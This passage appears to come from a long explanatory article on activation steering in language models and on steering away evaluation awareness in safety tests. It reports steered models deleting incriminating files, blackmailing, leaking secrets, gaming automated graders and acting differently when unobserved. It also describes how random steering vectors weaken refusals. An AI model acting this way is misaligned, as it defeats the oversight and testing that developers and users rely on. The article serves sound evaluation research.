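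Their significance tests compare the studied vector with the random control question by question. At strength 20, the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0003$). The result would therefore probably hold on new questions, but this does not show how the studied vector would rank among many new control vectors. They would need the test against a set of controls to find that out.

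### Random directions and refusal

Results from other studies differ on how much effect random vectors have. Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed the judge's scores by only about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, even at 7.5 times the calibrated steering coefficient. The median significant side effect in their cross-effect matrix was around 30 times larger. However, they tested random directions on only six entries of the matrix, with one random seed.

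In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese at layer 18. The language vector produced text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of equal length. In the opposite direction, the language vector cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while random vectors left it at 86.6%.

Refusal seems much easier to disturb. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2025) measured how often steered models complied with 100 harmful requests. Steering in random directions raised the rate from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the kind of request. Averaged over 1,000 random directions and all requests, the rate was 17% for Llama3-8B and 10% for Qwen2.5-7B. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so the increase does not come from mistaking nonsense for compliance.

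Directions with harmless meanings had a similar side effect. Llama3.1-8B complied 11% of the time on average across 1,000 SAE features, and 668 of the features made it comply with at least five of the 100 requests. In a smaller test on one request, SAE features raised compliance by only two to four percentage points more than random directions did at the same layer and strength. An experimenter who compared one of these features with the unsteered model might attribute the weaker refusals to the feature's concept, even though a random vector would have caused part of the effect.

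Direction still matters to refusal. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each trait vector that overlapped with the refusal direction, the vectors consistently had less effect on jailbreak success. A vector can weaken refusal both by opposing the refusal direction and by disturbing the model more generally.

### Strength, layer, outcome and model

Differences in steering strength probably explain much of the disagreement. Korznikov and colleagues added vectors 0.75 to 2 times as long as the average activation at nearly every token. Adding a random vector twice as long as the activation turns it by about 63 degrees, which leaves it closer to the random direction than to its original one. The strength of 20 that Gupta and Gupta preferred is about 19% of the average activation length they give for Qwen, and adding a vector of that size turns an activation by about 11 degrees. Gupta and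 Gupta also report that vectors 75% to 190% as long as the average activation severely damaged text from Llama models, which is nearly the same range that Korznikov and colleagues used.

Ong and colleagues calibrated their coefficients to keep the text intact, so even 7.5 times as much may still be a fairly gentle push.

**Layer** matters too, but no single depth is the most sensitive in every case. In Llama3-8B, random vectors weakened refusal most in the middle layers and much less in the late ones, but in Llama-3.2-1B, Srivastav found that they caused some drift between languages in the late layers. Even a well-chosen direction can fail at the wrong depth. When Gupta and Gupta subtracted their document-following direction from a trained Llama model at layer 15, the model followed the document 19.6 points less often than with a random vector. At layer 21, the gap was 1.8 points and not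 statistically significant.

**Outcome** may be as important as strength. The unsteered models complied with none of the harmful requests, so any change had to be an increase. A rating averaged over many prompts can stay the same while individual answers move up and down. Take a toy model that refuses a request as long as an internal score stays above zero. Each harmful request starts with a score of 2, and random vectors shift it by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of requests that the model answers is then

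$$P(\text{complies}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is 0.003% for $\sigma = 0.5$, 2.3% for $\sigma = 1$ and 16% for $\sigma = 2$. The average shift in the score is zero each time, yet doubling the strength from 1 to 2 makes failures about seven times as common.

Korznikov and colleagues found that a direction that weakened refusal of one harmful request usually did not weaken refusal of another, which also fits the toy model. If each request's score moves in its own way, different vectors will push different requests below zero. A safety check on a handful of requests would then miss most of the failures.

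Differences between models are harder to judge. Korznikov and colleagues used a steering strength of 2.0 for Llama3-8B and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the gap between 17% and 10% may come from the strength rather than the model. Srivastav attributes the late-layer drift in Llama-3.2-1B to the model's small size, but his other model has only 2 billion parameters and comes from a different family, so the comparison doesn't isolate size.

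The studies differ in all four respects, so comparing them can't show which matters most. Ong et al. and Korznikov et al. both used Qwen2.5-7B. Someone could apply the same random vectors to that model at a range of strengths and record both the judged behaviours and the refusals. If refusals failed at strengths where the average behaviour scores barely moved, that would explain at least part of the disagreement.

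### Different vectors, same target effect

Even a vector that beats every control may not represent the concept in its name. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering vectors are non-identifiable, which means that the model's behaviour can't reveal which of many vectors is the "right" one. For a small push, the change in the output scores is approximately

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha\, J v$$

where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each output score is to each dimension of the activation. If there is a direction $v_0$ with $J v_0 = 0$, then

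$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

So $v$ and $v + v_0$ point in different directions but have the same effect on the output. Adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ also works, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The proof holds only where the linear approximation holds. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Two vectors are equivalent on all prompts only if $v_0$ has no effect on any of them.

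Experimenters usually test a steering vector's target effect with a single score, such as a rating of formality, which doesn't determine the vector's side effects. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a vector $v$ to the activations changes the score by approximately $\alpha\, g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the score's gradient. Adding anything orthogonal to $g$ to the vector leaves this change the same, and a 4,096-dimensional space has 4,095 independent directions orthogonal to $g$. For example, if formality increases only with the first of two dimensions and warmth only with the second, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -3)$ have the same effect on formality, but the second also makes the model much colder. An experimenter who measures only formality can't tell which of the two they have found.

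Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They steered with $v$, then with $v$ plus a random orthogonal vector, and used classifiers to score the trait in the outputs. The difference averaged about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. The added vectors had length one, which may be small compared with $v$.

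They used added vectors as long as $v$ when they measured the change in next-token scores. The added vector changed these scores 85% to 105% as much as $v$ did on Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much on Llama. The change would have been 0% if the whole output had stayed the same, so these results don't support that strong claim, but they fit the weaker one. If the trait scores also stay the same with these longer vectors, then two vectors can have the same effect on the target trait while the model's predictions differ a good deal.

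Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding the orthogonal vector changed the next-token scores 27% to 53% less than replacing $v$ with a random vector of equal length. Geometry explains much of this difference. Replacing $v$ with a nearly orthogonal vector of equal length moves the activation $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as adding that vector to $v$, so a reduction of about 29% would be expected from distance alone. The reductions on Qwen were close to that, between 27% and 33%.

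Another test built two vectors for the same trait, one from the difference of means and one from the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their trait scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the most extreme case, two sentiment vectors for Llama pointed in partly opposite directions and gave similar scores. Very different vectors may have the same effect, but two vectors that hardly changed sentiment would also give similar scores. The comparison is informative only if both vectors produce clearly higher trait scores than the unsteered model.

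The equivalence did not hold in every case either. For truthfulness and agreeableness, $v$ and $v$ plus an orthogonal vector differed by up to about 0.7 standard deviations in one set of prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifiers, but noise in the scores would normally make a standardised difference smaller.

Non-identifiability is partly an opportunity for developers. If many vectors produce the same target effect, some probably have fewer side effects than others. A developer could build several vectors from different examples or with different methods, adjust their strengths until the target effects match, and keep the one that changes other behavior the least.

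## Steering against evaluation awareness in safety tests

Developers test a new model's safety by giving it chances to misbehave. For example, they might let it find files that show its own wrongdoing and a way to delete them unseen. Recent models often recognise such scenarios as tests, and sometimes mention this in their reasoning. Good behaviour in a recognised test is hard to interpret, because the model might behave worse in real use.

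Some developers use steering to reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested. They build a vector that represents "this is a test", subtract it from the activations while the model works through the scenario, and check whether the model behaves worse. If it does, they have some idea of how it would act when it doesn't recognise a test.

The inference fails if the vector changes behaviour by another route. Roughly, the change in misbehaviour is a sum of three parts:

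$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{awareness}} + \Delta_{\text{bundled}} + \Delta_{\text{disturbance}}$$

The change in a model's behaviour after steering can have three parts. The first arises because the model no longer recognises the test, and it is the only one the testers want. The second comes from anything else the vector encodes, such as caution or ethics. Adding any vector of the same size could cause the third. Control vectors can help estimate the third part, but they can't isolate the second.

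The method can also give false reassurance. If the vector removes only the model's remarks about testing, the model may keep behaving well because it still recognises the test.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes experiments with 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of the ten had become more active on safety tests during training. Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two short prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and the other described it as "having a conversation". Another pair described a scenario as fictional or real.

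The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong. The table also shows two other tests and, where Anthropic reports it, the rate for the older model Claude Sonnet 4.

| Test | Mentions being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
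| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors significantly reduced mentions of testing, but only some led to misaligned actions. As controls, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of testing by less and never caused a misaligned action.

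A single vector that beats ten controls has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, under the ranking test described in the previous section. The pattern across the group is stronger evidence. For example, if seven of the 14 vectors and none of the ten controls had caused misaligned actions, the probability of all seven falling among the 14 by chance would be about 1%. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the vectors as interchangeable, when several of them have closely related meanings.

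The random SAE features used as controls were also a poor match for the four vectors built from pairs of prompts. Anthropic scaled the SAE features to a standard length but multiplied the prompt-pair vectors by a constant, so those vectors varied in length. A random feature might have had a larger effect if Anthropic had scaled it to match the longest of them.

One honeypot shows how difficult the results are to interpret. The model plays an assistant that has been sharing a company's techniques with students, and it learns that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test. After the researchers subtracted the testing-versus-conversation vector, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The model may have silently recognised the test before steering removed that recognition. But the steered model did not reason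 about the deletion at all, as the unsteered model usually does when it misbehaves. The deletion could therefore be an off-target effect. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have damaged its reasoning.

The researchers also steered the model during automated audits, in which another AI model takes it through a scenario over many turns and rates its behaviour. They used 50 scenarios and lowered the steering strength because the model broke down more easily in long conversations. At least two vectors, "fake or suspicious content" and fictional-versus-real, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range produced by random features. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions instead of pursuing harmful goals of its own. In one audit,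 it trained a model on user data marked "do not use", while stating that this broke the rules.

Steering had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Almost every vector stopped it from mentioning tests, and its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably explains some of the improvement during training, but not all of it. It also notes that this need not involve deception, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

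Anthropic acknowledges that the vectors could represent good behaviour as well as evaluation awareness. It considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to ethics. This argument is weak for the feature labelled "rationalism and AI safety", because texts about AI safety often discuss how an AI ought to behave.

### Three later models

Anthropic repeated the experiments on later models but changed the vectors, controls and strengths. In the table, strength is relative to the average length of the activations in the model's middle layer.

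| Model | Vectors subtracted | Controls | Strength | Effect on misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Four from contrasting prompts, plus several SAE features | Random SAE features | 0.25, at the middle layer | Modest increases in audits, slight or none elsewhere |
| Opus 4.6 | Four from contrasting prompts | Unrelated pairs of sentences | 0.1, at all layers | Moderate increase in audits with one vector |
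| Mythos Preview, early version | Three new ones from contrasting prompts | Unrelated pairs of sentences | 0.1, at all layers | Moderate increase in audits with all three |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that steering with random features also made the model behave slightly worse in the audits, though by less than the chosen vectors did. Anthropic infers that disturbance from steering caused some of the increase in misbehaviour, but probably not all of it. Steering did not change the results of two tests of misbehaviour by agents. In a third, where the model can blackmail someone, some of the chosen vectors slightly increased misbehaviour, but the random features did not.

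On tests of deception and flattery, several evaluation-awareness vectors made Opus 4.5 behave worse, some made it behave better, and random vectors sometimes had effects of similar size. The model had rarely mentioned testing in these scenarios before steering, so the changes are plausibly off-target effects, although it could have recognised the tests without saying so.

Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness is less salient to Opus 4.5 than to Sonnet 4.5, but warns that the two experiments are not directly comparable. By the end of training, Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5, so a lack of awareness to remove can't alone explain why steering had a weaker effect on it. Awareness may affect Opus 4.5's behaviour less, or the new vectors may have been worse at removing it.

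For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a stricter control, replacing the random SAE features with vectors from sentence pairs unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. Only the testing-versus-conversation vector clearly raised misaligned behaviour in the audits. With that vector, Opus 4.6 behaved worse than unsteered Opus 4.5 but better than Sonnet 4.5.

The increase was mostly in cooperation with users who wanted to do harm and with harmful operator instructions. In tests of agent misbehaviour, misaligned actions stayed near zero, even where steering greatly reduced mentions of testing. Deception and flattery also stayed near zero. Subtracting evaluation-awareness or refusal vectors did not significantly change scores on biology questions, so the researchers found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming.

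Anthropic gives two interpretations of the audit result. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than the tests indicate. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including with real users. In that case, the vector could work as intended and still make the tests misleading about real use, because it would suppress a check that the model normally makes with real users.

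METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that misaligned actions by the model were very unlikely to lead to catastrophe, but recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

**Claude Mythos Preview.** In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic reports steering the model with vectors for three concepts: recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. All three reduced mentions of testing and increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly by making the model more cooperative with misuse. The steered model still behaved better than unsteered Opus 4.6. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Anthropic steered an early version, so the final model may respond differently.

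The third vector is an odd choice for isolating awareness. Its prompts contrast an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that doesn't, so the vector probably encodes deceptive behaviour as well as the belief that one is being observed. Subtracting it could therefore change behaviour directly, not only by reducing awareness.

The four cards don't show a clear trend across models. A strength of 0.25 at one layer turns an activation by about 14 degrees if the vector is orthogonal to it. A strength of 0.1 at every layer could produce a larger total change, because the pushes accumulate in the residual stream. For the later models, Anthropic chose roughly the highest strength that kept their text normal, which limits obvious damage but doesn't make the steering equivalent across models.

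### Awareness that the model does not mention

A model may still recognise tests even if it mentions them less often. In a separate set of audits, Anthropic chose its main examples from transcripts that don't mention evaluation, but says this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words. The researchers applied it to 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail test and had another model check the descriptions for signs of awareness. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions showed a sign. Subtracting the testing-versus-conversation vector nearly eliminated spoken awareness. It also substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but the rate remained fairly high.

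This way of counting makes the remaining rate hard to interpret. If the oracle finds signs of awareness at each token independently with probability $f$, the share of responses that count as aware is

$$1 - (1 - f)^{50}$$

With a false-alarm rate of 2% per token, 64% of responses would count as aware even if none were. The rule can also hide large reductions. If steering cut the rate per token from 10% to 3%, the share of aware responses would fall only from 99.5% to 78%. These figures are only a guide because they treat tokens in the same response as independent, which they are not. Still, a rate per token would have been more informative.

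For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a similar tool and reported the share of conversation turns that showed evaluation awareness. In the audits, 7.6% of turns showed some awareness, usually unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In transcripts from Anthropic's own use of the model for programming, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed any. Anthropic had excluded audits that told the model it was being tested, so such statements don't explain the difference. The difference is consistent with the model distinguishing tests from real use, but the programming tasks were also much less dramatic than the audits.

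Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness from contrasting prompts, much as it built the steering vectors. The probe's readings were noisy and only weakly correlated with the other tool's judgements, so at least one of the two must be a poor measure of awareness. If it is the probe, steering vectors built the same way may miss much of what they are meant to remove.

### The bookshelf vector

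A team at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the Opus 4.6 method on GLM-5, a model with publicly available weights. Their results, as summarised by Smith in the AI-generated news article *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, raise doubts about how many control vectors such experiments need.

The team used the blackmail test and applied vectors at all layers. They also tested mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not broken the model. One control vector came from two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. It changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness.

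The bookshelf vector's effect also depended on its sign. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, whereas with steering towards the top shelf the model often mentioned that it was being tested and did not blackmail anyone. So a vector with no apparent connection to testing changed both evaluation awareness and misbehaviour, as one would expect a real evaluation-awareness vector to do.

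Smith concludes that unrelated vectors have failed as a baseline and that laboratories should rely on them less, but the result seems a better reason to use many of them. A small set could easily miss a large effect like the bookshelf vector's, and Anthropic says only that it used "several" unrelated sentence pairs for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

Testers should also try each control in both directions. Unlike an evaluation-awareness vector, the bookshelf vector has no natural positive direction. An experimenter who steered only towards the top shelf would have recorded no blackmail and might have thought the control harmless.

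The effects in GLM-5 did not always grow steadily with steering strength. A single vector could also make the model mention testing less often and make blackmail rarer among the responses that didn't mention it. If only awareness of the test had kept the model from blackmail, one would expect blackmail to become more common in those responses.

The UK team nevertheless thinks that Anthropic's experiments are probably detecting a real effect, but that more work is needed to be confident. The system cards give this view some support. In Sonnet 4.5, none of the ten random features caused misaligned actions on the honeypots, and in Opus 4.6 the controls had much less effect than the testing-versus-conversation vector. GLM-5 may also be easier to disturb than the Claude models. Only a larger set of controls on a Claude model could show whether it has its own equivalent of the bookshelf vector.

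Some evidence also suggests that the vectors transfer poorly between models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports results for nine steering strategies on Kimi-K2.5, another open model. Of four strategies copied from the Claude cards, only the fictional-versus-real vector worked, and it changed harmfulness together with awareness. The same vector had little effect on Opus 4.6. A new strategy could steer awareness up or down, but harm fell in both directions at every strength tested. This suggests that the change in awareness is a poor guide to how the steering affected behaviour.

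### Models with a known deployment behaviour

Testers of an ordinary model don't know how it behaves when it isn't being tested, so they have nothing to compare the steered behaviour with. Hua and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* by using a model that had been trained to behave in a known way in deployment. Anthropic built some of its later steering vectors from their contrasting prompts.

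Suppose a model shows some behaviour at rate $T$ in tests it recognises, $D$ in deployment, and $S$ in tests with steering. The share of the gap that steering recovers is

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{S - T}{D - T}$$

In a hypothetical example, a model trained to behave differently in tests misbehaves 10% of the time in tests it recognises and 50% of the time in deployment. If steering raises the rate in tests to 40%, it has closed 30 points of the 40-point gap, or 75%. Experimenters can use this percentage to compare vectors, layers and strengths, and to see when stronger steering pushes the rate past the deployment level.

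For Sonnet 4.5 on the honeypots, $T$ was 0% and the largest value of $S$ was about 9%, but $D$ is unknown and can't be inferred from the steering experiment. If $D$ were 9%, steering would have recovered all of the gap. If it were 30%, steering would have recovered less than a third, and if it were 2%, steering would have exaggerated the misbehaviour more than fourfold.

Success on a trained model would show that a vector *can* remove the effect of recognising a test, at least when training has created a clear difference between test and deployment behaviour. An ordinary model might recognise tests in several ways, each affecting its behaviour differently. Its good behaviour might also depend on ethical considerations the test raises, and a steering vector could disturb those directly. A setting that works on the trained model is therefore a reasonable starting point for an ordinary one,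 but it doesn't give the missing value of $D$.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* trained a model to change its behaviour in evaluations, then split the usual steering direction into one part for recognising the situation and another for choosing an action. Steering with a recognition direction made the model act more as it did in evaluations, without a proportional rise in remarks about testing. This suggests that unspoken awareness can affect behaviour, at least in a model trained this way.

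In further experiments that combined steering with ablation, the model's talking about the test reinforced the change in its behaviour. This bears on a pattern in the Sonnet 4.5 audits, where settings with fewer mentions of testing tended to produce more concerning behaviour. Anthropic could not tell whether an underlying awareness of the test caused both the mentions and the better behaviour, or whether mentioning the test itself made the model behave better. Results from the trained model suggest that both can happen.

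### Steering towards an automated grader

A vector can change performance on safety tests even when it does not encode whether the model is being tested. In a 2026 experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, researchers built a vector from 270 pairs of prompts, all of which announced an evaluation. One prompt in each pair said that a script would check the model's answer, and the other said that a human would evaluate it.

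Steering towards the automated grader made the model more willing to cause a death and to leak secrets in fictional scenarios, and less truthful on questions about common misconceptions. In text-based adventure games, it sought power and killed more often, but deceived and manipulated less. It also described itself as less agreeable and more Machiavellian. The only effect in the blackmail scenario was a slight improvement.

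The researchers suspect, but are unsure, that training has given the model different personas for different contexts, perhaps including a ruthless one for automatically graded tasks. A simpler possibility is that the model treats these tasks as games with nothing real at stake.

A reader pointed out that the prompts varied two things at once. The script checked for the correct answer, while the human judged overall quality. To separate the two, the reader wrote prompts for all four combinations of machine or human ($M$, $H$) and correctness or quality ($C$, $Q$), and used the average activations for each to define an evaluator direction and a criterion direction:

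$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(MC - HC) + (MQ - HQ)\right] \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(MC - MQ) + (HC - HQ)\right]$$

Adding the two directions gives $e + c = MC - HQ$, the original contrast. The directions overlapped, so the reader subtracted from each its component along the other to get $e'$ and $c'$.

The table compares these with the original vector and one random vector of the same length. Each cell gives the figure for steering at a strength of −0.3, then at +0.3. For the original vector, −0.3 steers towards a human grader. The last column shows the gap between an answer's score under the stated grading rule and its general quality, so a higher figure means more gaming of the rule.

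| Vector | Causes a death | Leaks secrets | Gaming of the grading rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% → 84% | 34% → 92% | 5 → 32 |
| Evaluator only ($e'$) | 32% → 74% | 82% → 90% | 8 → 30 |
| Criterion only ($c'$) | 22% → 92% | 38% → 92% | 11 → 16 |
| Random | 54% → 36% | 94% → 48% | 17 → 14 |

The evaluator direction accounted for most of the effect on gaming, and the criterion direction accounted for most of the effect on leaking. Both changed the rate of lethal actions. A label such as "automated grader" therefore covers at least two influences, and a vector for "being tested" could easily contain both, since a test usually implies a grader and a standard of success.

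Flipping the random vector's sign changed leaking by 46 points, compared with 58 for the original vector. It changed gaming by only 3 points, compared with 27 for the original. The evidence that the concept matters is therefore much stronger for gaming than for leaking. But there was only one random vector, and the reader described the whole analysis as rushed. Because the overlap was removed from both directions, the table also can't show what the overlap does on its own.

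As a different check, the original researchers replaced the automated-grader prompt with one that didn't mention grading. Steering away from the human grader along the resulting direction did not make the model more misaligned in the fictional scenarios. They infer that the harmful shift in those scenarios comes mostly from the model expecting an automated grader rather than from it no longer expecting a human one.

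### Two kinds of evaluation awareness

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divides Qwen3-32B's remarks about testing into two kinds: those where the model reasons that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions, and those where it reasons that the user is testing its boundaries. The paper found that, on the FORTRESS dataset, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was about ability. The gap appeared under every steering condition tested.

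To check whether remarks about testing affect behaviour, the researchers inserted one at the start of the reasoning in responses that had none. Ten of the 11 insertions changed compliance in the expected direction.

A single rate of evaluation awareness can therefore be misleading. As an invented example, suppose a model responds to 100 harmful requests. It treats 30 as tests of ability and complies with 70% of them, treats 30 as tests of safety and complies with 30%, and mentions no test on the other 40, where it complies with 50%. Two steering vectors each halve the rate of evaluation awareness, and the model then complies with 50% of the affected requests, the same rate as when it mentions no test.

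| Condition | Mentions a test of ability | Mentions a test of safety | Mentions no test | Total aware | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60% | 50 |
| Vector A | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30% | 56 |
| Vector B | 0 | 30 | 70 | 30% | 44 |

Both vectors would count as achieving 50% suppression, but the model looks more dangerous with vector A and safer with vector B. A vector that removed equal numbers of both kinds would leave compliance at 50, and testers might wrongly conclude that evaluation awareness did not affect the model.

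The UK team that studied GLM-5 also tried two vectors that target the model's representation of a test's purpose, such as measuring safety or capability, rather than of whether it is being tested. According to Smith, early results suggest that these may work at least as well as suppressing evaluation awareness altogether. They would need the same controls, since steering with a vector for something unrelated, such as a bookshelf, can apparently also change the rate of blackmail.

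## Using natural variation instead of an imposed change

Researchers can avoid the side effects of a steering vector by comparing responses that differ without steering. When a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before answering) is given the same prompt twice, one response may mention that the prompt looks like a test while the other doesn't. If recognising a test improves a model's behaviour, as steering experiments suggest, the responses that mention a test should show better behaviour.

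This approach exchanges one problem for another. Nothing disturbs the model, but nobody controls what else differs between the responses.

### Quasi-experiments

In a randomised experiment, the researcher assigns the treatment at random, so treated and untreated cases otherwise differ only by chance. A quasi-experiment estimates a causal effect from differences that the researcher did not assign at random. It assumes that, without the treatment, the treated cases would have had the same average outcome as the untreated ones.

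Let $A$ be 1 if a response mentions a test and 0 if it doesn't, let $Y$ be 1 if the model complies with a harmful request, and let $Y^0$ be what the model would have done without the mention. Then

$$\underbrace{E[Y|A=1] - E[Y|A=0]}_{\text{observed difference}} = \underbrace{E[Y - Y^0|A=1]}_{\text{effect of the mention}} + \underbrace{E[Y^0|A=1] - E[Y^0|A=0]}_{\text{confounding}}$$

The last part is zero if the assumption holds. Otherwise it adds to the effect or hides it, and the data alone don't show how large it is.

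Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, distinguish two uses of "quasi-experimental." The first covers studies whose assumptions are uncontroversial, as when a lottery decides who receives money. The second covers any method that can adjust for unobserved confounding if certain assumptions hold, however doubtful they are. They argue that only the first kind deserves extra trust, which would exclude most difference-in-differences studies.

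Few researchers describe their language model studies as quasi-experiments. *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) is an exception. In that study, people rated software specifications that Claude and Llama had written from food-safety rules, and the researchers could not fully randomise who rated what. The same reasoning applies to comparisons of a model's own responses.

### An invented example of confounding

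Suppose a researcher samples 100 responses to each of two harmful requests and notes which ones mention being tested.

| | Mention a test | Compliance with a mention | Compliance without a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 80 of 100 | 10% (8 of 80) | 10% (2 of 20) |
| Prompt B | 20 of 100 | 50% (10 of 20) | 50% (40 of 80) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 18% (18 of 100) | 42% (42 of 100) |

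When the two prompts are pooled, the model complies 24 percentage points less often in responses that mention a test, but within each prompt the difference is zero. The whole gap is due to confounding, because most of the responses that mention a test come from prompt A, which the model usually refuses whether or not it mentions a test. Prompt A might be a crude request for bomb instructions, which looks like a test and is easy to refuse.

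The remedy is to compare responses to the same prompt, then average the differences across prompts. This removes confounding by any feature of the prompt, measured or not, but not by differences that arise during the reasoning. For example, a response that starts by calling the request dangerous may become more likely both to mention a test and to end in a refusal.

Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem inside the model. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, they may cause it, or another concept encoded in an earlier layer may affect both. Observing more prompts doesn't show which explanation is right unless the activations and the other concept vary separately.

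### When awareness arises by itself

A 2026 study made the comparison within prompts for eight open-weight reasoning models, among them GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. The researchers used four benchmarks of 500 items each:

- **Safety:** how harmful the answer is, from 0 to 4.
- **Alignment:** whether the model makes the aligned choice when misbehaving would help it reach a goal.
- **Moral dilemmas:** whether it prefers the best outcome or sticks to a rule.
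- **Political opinion:** whether it takes a left-leaning, right-leaning or noncommittal position.

Each model answered every item ten times. When some responses to an item mentioned an evaluation and others didn't, the researchers compared the majority answers of the two groups.

They also edited the reasoning. In the insertion test, they took reasoning with no mention of an evaluation, added a sentence that mentioned one, and let the model continue. As a control, they inserted a reflective sentence unrelated to evaluation at the same place. In the removal test, they cut the reasoning just before the first mention of an evaluation and resampled until the model finished without mentioning one. The control kept the first mention and resampled everything after it, so both versions went through the same cutting and resampling.

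The study reports effects as Cohen's ω, which compares two sets of answer shares. In its usual form, with $p_i$ and $q_i$ for the share of answers in category $i$ with and without awareness,

$$\omega = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(p_i - q_i)^2}{q_i}}$$

By convention, 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 a medium one and 0.5 a large one. The table gives results pooled over the eight models.

| Comparison | Effect of awareness |
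|---|---|
| Arose spontaneously | Up to 0.31, mainly on safety; no shift above 3.7 points |
| Removed from the reasoning | Up to 0.12 |
| Inserted a third of the way through | Up to 0.06 |
| Inserted at the very start | 0.27 on political opinion, where noncommittal answers rose by 11.3 points |

A shift of 3.7 points can count as a medium effect because ω divides by the original share. A 3.7-point change gives an ω of 0.07 if half of all answers were originally unsafe, but 0.26 if only 2% were. Unsafe answers were rare in this study, so percentage points are a better guide to how much the behaviour changed.

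The researchers conclude that remarks about evaluation have very little effect on what the models do. They think a model often settles on an answer early and mentions the evaluation afterwards. This would explain why a sentence at the start moved political answers by 11.3 points, while the same kind of sentence a third of the way through had almost no effect (ω = 0.01).

The effects varied between models, which the averages don't show. On political opinion, inserting remarks about being tested moved GPT-OSS-120B 26.1 points to the left (ω = 0.41), while the other models that moved became noncommittal. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on safety. In the experiments described in the previous section, the same model complied more when it thought a test concerned ability and less when it thought the test concerned safety. The eight-model study did not separate remarks about ability tests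 from remarks about safety tests, so opposite effects could have partly cancelled there too.

The majority vote also discards information. If the model complies in one of five responses with a mention and two of five without, most responses are refusals in both conditions, so the item shows no change. If it complies in two of five with a mention and three of five without, the item counts as a complete switch. The first case is likely to be more common on a benchmark where models nearly always behave well, so voting probably makes the safety effect look smaller.

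Removal was difficult because the models often mentioned the evaluation again, and the researchers frequently reached their limit of 20 attempts. If a model mentions an evaluation in 98% of continuations, the chance of at least one clean continuation in 20 is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. At 90%, the chance is 88%. The removal results are therefore least informative about the items that the model most consistently identified as evaluations.

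### What differs between two responses to one prompt

This study seems to conflict with the steering experiments, in which suppressing awareness made some models behave worse. The way language models generate text may explain part of the conflict. Before a model writes the first word of its reasoning, its activations depend only on the prompt, so they are the same in all ten responses apart from tiny numerical differences. If the model has already recognised the test by then, it has done so in every response, including those that never mention the test.

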